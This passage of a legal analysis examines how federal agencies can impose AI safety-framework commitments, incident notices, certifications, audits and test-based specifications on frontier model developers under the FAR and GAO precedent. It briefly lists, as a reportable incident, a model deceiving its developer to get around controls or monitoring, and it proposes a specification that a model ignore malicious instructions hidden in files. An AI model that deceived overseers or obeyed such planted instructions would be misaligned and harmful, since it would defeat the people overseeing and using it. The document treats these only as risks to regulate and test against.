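> The Contractor shall maintain the safety framework in effect on the date of award and apply it to every model it develops. The Contractor shall not weaken any commitment in the framework without the Contracting Officer's written consent.

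The first version leaves the developer in control of its framework, while the second gives a contracting officer a veto over a company's policy on severe risks, even for models the government never buys. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Adding a customer to that process would be a major change in how the company governs itself. If no private customer has such a right, the agency needs special approval for the clause, no matter how many developers publish frameworks.

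The first version does not require the vendor to comply with its framework. State law already requires compliance, but a contractual duty to comply would make every departure from the framework a possible ground for termination, which is much closer to F3. The first version would also require nothing if the state laws were no longer in force, or if the delivered model were below the 10^26 threshold. An agency worried about this could require "a published safety framework" without mentioning the law. That clause would depend entirely on voluntary practice, so the agency would need better evidence from private contracts to support it.

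Under the old rule, an agency with decent market research could probably have added the first version without a waiver. The agency would have needed an addendum, because the old 12.302(b) prohibited tailoring the paragraph on obeying the law. The model text does not prohibit tailoring that paragraph. If the agency's version of 52.212-4 still includes the paragraph, the contracting officer can reasonably treat a sentence about the framework as tailoring, which requires no approval. As a separate clause, the same sentence would need a deviation, unless the agency's supplement directs officers to use it. A cautious agency might still prefer an individual deviation so that it does not have to prove the term is customary.

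Both versions are harder to use when the agency buys through a reseller. A reseller has no safety framework of its own, and section 3307 restricts the clauses that a contractor must pass on to its suppliers. The agency could ask the reseller to identify the developer's framework, but it should contract directly with the developer if it wants an enforceable promise.

### Notice of changes and incidents

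Part of F2 is also close to what developers already do. State law gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, along with its reasons. Anthropic goes further, promising to publish each new version of its voluntary policy on or before the date it takes effect and to keep a log of the differences. A clause asking the developer to email the agency when it publishes a change would add only a very small new promise to the customer, and it would save a contracting officer from checking a website.

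An agency might also want 30 days' notice before a developer drops a safeguard, so that it can object or find another supplier. The state laws require publication after the change, and Anthropic can meet its promise on the day of the change. The agency would therefore need either evidence that private customers get earlier notice or approval for an unusual term.

Incident notices depart further from customary practice, because state laws require developers to report incidents to state officials instead of to customers. All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. California and Illinois may share them with the federal government, so an agency could learn of an incident without F2, but it has no right to the information. Sellers may promise to notify private customers when someone steals their data. Such promises would not be good evidence that F2 is customary under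 the reasoning in *Verizon Wireless*, because F2 covers incidents that may have nothing to do with the customer's data.

The definition of an incident also needs care. The three state laws cover:

- theft of a frontier model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
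- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

This definition would not require a report if someone stole a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone. An agency using that model to protect its networks would want to know immediately. The agency could write a broader definition into F2, but it could not then say that the clause repeats an existing legal duty. Reporting deadlines also differ by state. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours and California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A federal clause with a 72-hour limit would match two of the three.

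F2 would not normally remove the need for the state reports. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A developer can report the same incident to both California and a federal agency, so a simple duty to notify the agency creates no conflict. A clause that barred the developer from telling anyone else about the incident probably would create one, and the agency would then have unintentionally weakened a safety law.

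An agency supplement could even reduce developers' paperwork. California and New York may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least substantially equivalent to their own rules. A developer could then comply with state law by following the federal rule, although it would still have to send New York copies of its reports. Illinois has a similar procedure, but the federal document must also require independent audits. A clause in a single contract is unlikely to qualify, but one in a published supplement might if it was meant to address catastrophic risk.

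### Certified compliance

F3 requires the developer either to certify that it complies with its framework or to submit to an outside audit. Under a separate statute, *Contract clauses and certifications* (41 U.S.C. § 1304), the FAR may require contractors to certify something only if a statute specifically imposes the requirement or if the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy, a White House budget official, approves a written justification from the FAR Council. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Certifications* (2026) repeats this rule.

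An agency that wants the requirement in its own procurement regulations faces a similar test. Unless a statute specifically requires the certification, the agency's senior procurement executive must justify it in writing and the head of the agency must approve it in writing. Koses approved GSA's language-model clause himself, but if it had included a certification, he would probably have needed the GSA administrator's signature. GSA could argue that a class deviation is not a regulation, but the deviation has the same effect, so a careful agency would get the signature.

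An executive order cannot replace these approvals, because section 1304 refers only to statutes. A general law on safe AI would not replace them either, because under the same section a law requires a certification only if it specifically provides for one.

These restrictions cover regulations, so they do not clearly stop a contracting officer from negotiating a certification in a single contract. Section 1304 also requires the FAR Council to discourage the repeated use of nonstandard clauses, and to require approval for repeated use from someone above the contracting officer. An officer who put F3 into every AI contract one deviation at a time would also be subject to that rule.

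The certification would matter most because of the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false statement material to a claim for payment can owe three times the government's damages, plus penalties. Knowledge includes reckless disregard for the truth. Private whistleblowers can bring these cases on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery. New York's act and the Illinois bill expressly create no private right of action, so F3 would let private people pursue a kind of misconduct that the states chose to leave to their attorneys general. A developer would have good reason to resist F3 even if it intended to follow its framework.

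A false claims case is possible without F3, for example if a developer sends invoices while hiding a serious breach of F1. But the certification makes such a case easier to bring because it gives the whistleblower a specific signed statement to challenge.

Much of a typical framework is poorly suited to certification because compliance is hard to check. It would be hard to show, for example, that OpenAI had failed to minimize a risk "sufficiently". Procedures are easier to check. Anthropic, for instance, promises to share its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and a certification that it had done so would be clearly true or false. If certification made such promises risky, developers might replace them with vaguer ones, leaving the government with less information than it has now.

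### Frameworks that change during the contract

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The February rewrite removed Anthropic's commitment to reduce the risks from its models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework a "living document" and expects to keep updating it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* will also change as the company's processes and legal duties change.

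If F3 refers to the framework in force at signature, the certification can be out of date within weeks. The developer would then have to keep an old policy for one customer or get the contracting officer's written agreement to each update. If F3 refers to the current framework, a developer can avoid a breach by weakening the framework first. Still, there is a good reason not to punish every revision: GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place commitments it would not follow.

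The most workable clause would have the developer certify once a year that it had followed each version of its safety framework while that version was in force, and list any exceptions. The developer could then report a failure without making a false statement, and the agency would learn of changes to the framework. If the agency disliked the changes, it could stop using the model or terminate the contract for convenience. The clause would still need approval, but the developer would have less reason to refuse to sign.

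### Outside audits

The rule on certifications doesn't apply to an audit, because section 1304 covers statements by a contractor or offeror, not an independent auditor's report. From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, describe any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls.

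The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy. After that, a clause requiring the same copy would be as easy to defend as the narrow F1. An agency that wants to choose the auditor or see the full report would be asking for more than Illinois requires, since even state officials receive a redacted version. The audit checks whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

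Before 2028, an agency has little to rely on. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only the policy's main procedural commitments, and customers have no right to it. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Illinois act is the only AI law in the United States with an audit requirement. The firm also describes a bipartisan congressional discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee the auditors of large developers. If Congress enacted something similar, audits would become a national practice. An agency still couldn't say that F3 carried out a statute unless a law applied to federal purchases.

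The approvals for certifications under section 1304 apply whichever version of the FAR an agency uses.

| Clause | Codified FAR | Model text |
|---|---|---|
| F1, repeating the developer's legal duty | Probably no waiver | No approval if the officer can tailor the duty to obey the law; otherwise deviation or supplement clause |
| F1, freezing the framework or giving the agency a veto | Waiver | Deviation or supplement clause |
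| F2, notice when the developer publishes a change | Probably no waiver | Deviation or supplement clause, unless the officer can defend it as tailoring |
| F2, advance notice of changes, or notice of incidents | Waiver, unless private customers have similar rights | Deviation or supplement clause |
| F3, certification in one contract | Waiver | Individual deviation |
| F3, certification in an agency's regulations | Written approval from the agency head, unless a statute requires it | The same |
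| F3, certification in the FAR | Written approval from the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy, unless a statute requires it | The same |
| F3, copy of a published audit report, from 2028 | Probably no waiver | Deviation or supplement clause, unless the officer can defend it as tailoring |
| F3, audit on the agency's own terms | Waiver | Deviation or supplement clause |

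## Safety requirements placed in the specification or the evaluation criteria

An agency can ask for some of the same safety measures without adding a clause. Part 12 limits the terms of the contract, but the agency decides what it needs and states it in the specification, the part of the solicitation that describes the product or service. The agency also chooses the evaluation criteria, which determine the qualities that earn an offer higher marks. Safety requirements in the specification or criteria work well for the model offered at the time of award, but much less well for later versions and for risks to people outside the agency.

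### What the agency decides for itself

Section 12.205 of *FAR Overhaul* requires an agency to get a deviation for other "provisions or clauses", but it does not mention the product description. The rewritten Part 11 of the same document tells agencies to state their requirements, as far as practicable, in terms such as the functions or performance they need. A requirement that a model ignore malicious instructions hidden in the files it reads would be a requirement of this kind.

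GAO gives agencies wide discretion over specifications and evaluation criteria. In *Blue Origin Florida, LLC* (2019), a protest over rocket launches for national security satellites, GAO treated the agency as primarily responsible for determining the government's needs. Unusual requirements also do not normally make a purchase noncommercial. For example, GAO found no basis to sustain a protest by a company called Alpha, which argued that GSA could not use commercial procedures to buy security containers made only to federal specifications.

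An agency could therefore require a model that comes with documented test results. But the rule against demanding unpublished technical information about software covers "offerors" as well as contractors, so it applies even at the proposal stage. The agency can still invite developers to volunteer that information and give them credit for it in the evaluation.

In *BCG Federal Corporation* (2023), GAO upheld GSA's requirement that bidders break down their labor rates, even though BCG said it did not price its work that way for any client. Most of the work was noncommercial, so Part 12's limit on unusual terms did not apply, and the decision does not clearly support a stronger demand where that limit does apply.

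An agency can also test the competing models before it chooses one. Under section 12.203, the agency considers how well each product meets the government's requirement, and testing is an obvious way to find out. Section 12.105 requires agencies to rely on the seller's testing before acceptance, but an agency comparing offers has not reached that stage. It can test the models through the access that developers sell to any business, within the license terms.

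### Where a requirement becomes a contract term

Moving a requirement into the specification did not always avoid the old rule. In GAO's *Crescent Helicopters* (2000), the Interior Department was buying helicopter services, mainly for fighting wildfires. Its solicitations had 20 pages of technical specifications, including qualifications for pilots and mechanics. Crescent argued that private customers did not ask for these.

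GAO tested the qualifications against customary commercial practice even though they were in the specifications. It compared them with a commercial aviation contract and found counterparts for all but one. For example, the government and the commercial contract both required mechanics to have 12 months' experience with the same category of aircraft. GAO found nothing in the commercial contracts like the remaining qualification, a flight test that the government could require each pilot to pass. It still denied the protest because the department had obtained a waiver while the case was pending.

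The flight test is closely analogous to a government-run test of an AI model during a contract. The department had a good reason to check pilots' skills, but GAO still looked for a similar commercial practice or a waiver.

Two tribunals later reviewed the same GSA solicitation for an online travel system, under a contract that could last 15 years. The contractor had to keep the system current as federal travel policy and security standards changed. CW Government Travel (CWTSatoTravel) objected to these and other duties in the statement of work.

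In *CWTSatoTravel* (2011), GAO found that the updates were reasonably necessary to meet GSA's needs. It did not decide whether they were customary, because the company had not shown that the use of commercial procedures hurt its ability to compete.

The company then sued, and the U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2011) did examine customary commercial practice. It upheld nine requirements under Part 12, relying on GSA's market research, which showed, for instance, that travel companies often changed a system's settings for a customer without charging separately. But the court struck down the requirement to fix prices at the outset for all 15 years, because GSA had shown only that contracts of that length were common. GSA's waiver of the usual five-year limit did not justify the requirement, because it did not address commercial pricing.

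After losing the *Red River* trash protest, the Army argued more broadly that it could add a term to meet a government need as long as the service remained commercial. GAO rejected this in *Department of the Army* (2016), reasoning that the duty to buy commercial items that meet the government's needs is separate from the ban on unusual terms. GAO also did not accept the Army's argument that pricing by the ton was not a "term or condition," but it did not define the phrase.

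None of these decisions gives a general test for separating requirements from terms. The most sensible distinction is between what the product must be or do and what the seller must do during the contract. A minimum score on a security test describes the product, while a duty to give government testers access before each release governs the seller's conduct. That duty probably counts as a clause wherever the agency puts it, because the codified definition covers any term or condition that applies after award.

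Agencies have a better argument under the new rule that the limit does not cover specifications, because section 12.205 refers to provisions and clauses, while the old 12.302(c) referred more broadly to "terms or conditions". In *Smelkinson Sysco*, as excerpted on Wifcon, GAO treated the food agency's disclosure requirements as tailoring of 52.212-4 because the standard clause did not contain them. If that reasoning still applies, a developer could argue that a requirement in the specification is also tailoring and must therefore reflect customary commercial practice.

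### Higher marks under 52.212-2

Agencies use the evaluation provision, 52.212-2, to tell bidders how they will choose among them. Under *FAR Overhaul*, an agency must use it for purchases above $9 million and may use it for smaller ones. Contracting officers "should" tailor it "for the acquisition", and the customary commercial practice limit on tailoring 52.212-4 does not apply. An agency can therefore score bids on safety without showing that private buyers do the same.

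Evaluation factors must still relate to the purchase. For most commercial purchases, they need be no more detailed than technical capability, price and past performance. In the launch solicitation at issue in *Blue Origin*, the Air Force went further and made "systems risks and mitigation" a technical subfactor. Blue Origin's protest did not depend on that subfactor, so GAO did not rule on it, but an AI buyer could reasonably use a similar one. A safety framework could count as evidence of how a developer would handle security weaknesses in the service it is selling.

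The agency must also disclose its evaluation factors, and in a formal competition those factors must support a meaningful comparison of proposals. Blue Origin successfully challenged the Air Force's plan to choose the best pair of companies by considering how well their proposals complemented each other. GAO held that bidders could not compete intelligently on that basis. A factor that rewards any published safety framework would not distinguish between serious bidders if they all have one. The agency would need to score the framework's contents, such as how the developer protects model weights or corrects weaknesses after release.

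When agencies evaluate past performance, they may use information from outside the government, and for emerging technology they should consider a company's commercial experience. A developer that repeatedly failed to warn business customers about harmful changes could receive a lower rating.

A minimum standard is simpler. The agency can reject any model that fails its safety test and buy the cheapest one that passes. This general method is called lowest-priced, technically acceptable, and GAO upheld the Forest Service's choice of it for helicopter services. However, a developer gains nothing by exceeding the minimum.

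An agency can also obtain binding promises by giving bidders credit for them in the evaluation. GSA's travel solicitation listed optional "objectives" that became mandatory once a bidder offered them and GSA accepted. GAO sustained the protest against these objectives only because the solicitation did not make clear whether bidders could refuse one and still win. An agency buying AI could use the same method to invite developers to promise notice of model changes. A losing bidder might object that the agency had rewarded an unusual term, and these decisions do not settle whether that objection would succeed.

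### A solicitation for a frontier model

Suppose an agency wants hosted access to a frontier model that will find and fix weaknesses in the agency's own software. The agency could use the following language without adding a separate safety clause.

| Solicitation language | What it secures at award | What it leaves open afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification:** "The offered model shall ignore malicious instructions hidden in files in at least 98 percent of the agency's test cases." | A model that meets the standard | The next version may do worse |
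| **Specification:** "The offeror shall identify published results of tests of the offered model's cyber capabilities." | Evidence about one version | No results for later versions |
| **Evaluation:** "The agency will test the offered model before award, using access available to business customers." | The agency's own evidence | No access to a successor before release |
| **Evaluation:** "The agency will give higher marks for a published framework that explains how the offeror protects weights and corrects weaknesses after release." | A preference for a stronger framework | The developer may weaken the framework |
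| **Optional objective:** "The agency will give credit for a promise to give notice before replacing the model. An accepted promise becomes a contract requirement." | A binding promise, if the winner makes one | Nothing, if the winner makes no promise |

If the developer replaces the model two months after award, the agency's test results are out of date. The agency could partly fix this by applying the 98 percent standard to "each version supplied under this contract". It could then use the inspection paragraph to reject a version that failed. If the developer did not correct the problem, the agency could send a cure notice, the warning that Part 12 normally requires before a termination for cause.

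The travel decisions support a continuing requirement of this kind, but they also show how a seller can limit it. GSA let bidders state assumptions about, for example, the number of security changes each year. Work beyond an accepted assumption required a new agreement. A developer could similarly price its offer on the assumption that only two major versions a year would have to meet the agency's standard.

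Even the stronger wording would not let the agency test a successor before release. It also would not protect the public from the developer's other sales. The developer could add safeguards to the agency's service, pass every test, and sell the same model to other customers without those safeguards. The agency would need a different legal basis to control those sales.

Evaluation criteria are also useful only when there is a competition. They have no effect when an agency orders a model without comparing it to others, as it could under GSA's original $1 deals for OpenAI and Anthropic models. Those deals went through Schedule contracts held by a reseller, Carahsoft. Ask Sage, another company that sold through Carahsoft, protested that the deals materially expanded those contracts. According to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025), GAO dismissed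 the protests because a supplier or subcontractor generally cannot bring that kind of challenge.

### Whether this evades the statute

A developer could object that Congress, in limiting contract clauses, did not intend to let agencies put the same demands in the specification instead. The objection is strong for a demand such as T2, because calling early access a "characteristic" of the model does not change what the developer must do. GAO rejected the Army's argument for a similar reason, that agencies could otherwise keep expanding what counts as customary.

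The objection is much weaker for a test of the product itself. Part 12 tells agencies to buy commercial products that meet their needs, which would make little sense if they had to accept whatever the market offered. A private company may also reject a model that performs badly in the company's own tests.

Agencies must still research the market and avoid needlessly restricting competition, which limits what they can specify. An agency that names one developer's model without allowing equivalents must document its reasons. Above the simplified acquisition threshold, it must also write a justification, get it approved, and publish it. Guidance quoted in Thompson Hine's *FAR Part 11* calls for requirements that are "aligned with commercial practices" and not overly prescriptive.

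These checks mostly protect competition, so they do not fully replace the limit on unusual terms. In *CWTSatoTravel*, the company argued that nobody could comply with GSA's update requirements. GAO disagreed because GSA had shown a need for them and the company had not convincingly refuted it. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims has said that a small number of bidders does not make a solicitation unduly restrictive. This matters for frontier AI because the market has few developers.

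A more recent software protest also failed. FCN complained that the Internal Revenue Service had set unnecessary requirements and had effectively chosen Nutanix products in advance. OrangeSlices' *Protest Denial Decision Posted* (2026) reports that GAO denied part of the protest and dismissed the rest in May 2026.

Sellers sometimes successfully challenge requirements that their products do not meet. Jackson Kelly's *Sometimes the Agency Must Consider the “Best” Tool* (2017) describes how Global SuperTanker Services did so with a firefighting solicitation. An agency that sets a 98 percent threshold should therefore be able to explain why 95 percent would not be enough.

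The formal rulemaking could make market research less demanding. According to Cohen Seglias' *FAR Reform in Progress*, the proposals would remove the suggested procedures for market research and let an agency use commercial market acceptance as the only criterion for whether an item meets its requirements. That option would suit an agency that needs to buy quickly, but a model's popularity is poor evidence that it is safe for a particular use.

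### Demands unrelated to the agency's use

An agency's wish to make AI safer for everyone probably does not count as a need in this sense. Part 10 of *FAR Overhaul* refers to the agency's "legitimate needs", and the technical factor concerns how well the product meets them. The older 12.202(b), reproduced in Chan Robles' *48 C.F.R. PART 12*, connected need to the agency's own use more clearly, since for larger purchases the agency's statement of need generally explained how it intended to use the product.

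The link does not have to be narrow. An agency that relies on a model to defend its networks has an interest in how well the developer protects the weights, because a thief could study the model for weaknesses, and in how quickly the developer corrects dangerous behavior. But an agency that wants a model to summarize tax forms would struggle to explain why it needs the developer to have a policy on biological weapons, which may be very important to the public but has little effect on the summaries.

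The government can require things unrelated to a product's performance when it has separate authority to do so. The Army Corps of Engineers, for example, required a project labor agreement, which sets employment terms with unions, for construction at Ellsworth Air Force Base. HHI Corporation argued that this improperly limited competition, and GAO denied the protest. The agreement concerned labor relations, not building design, but the FAR has specific rules on such agreements. A contracting officer who invents a public safety duty for AI developers has no comparable rule to rely on.
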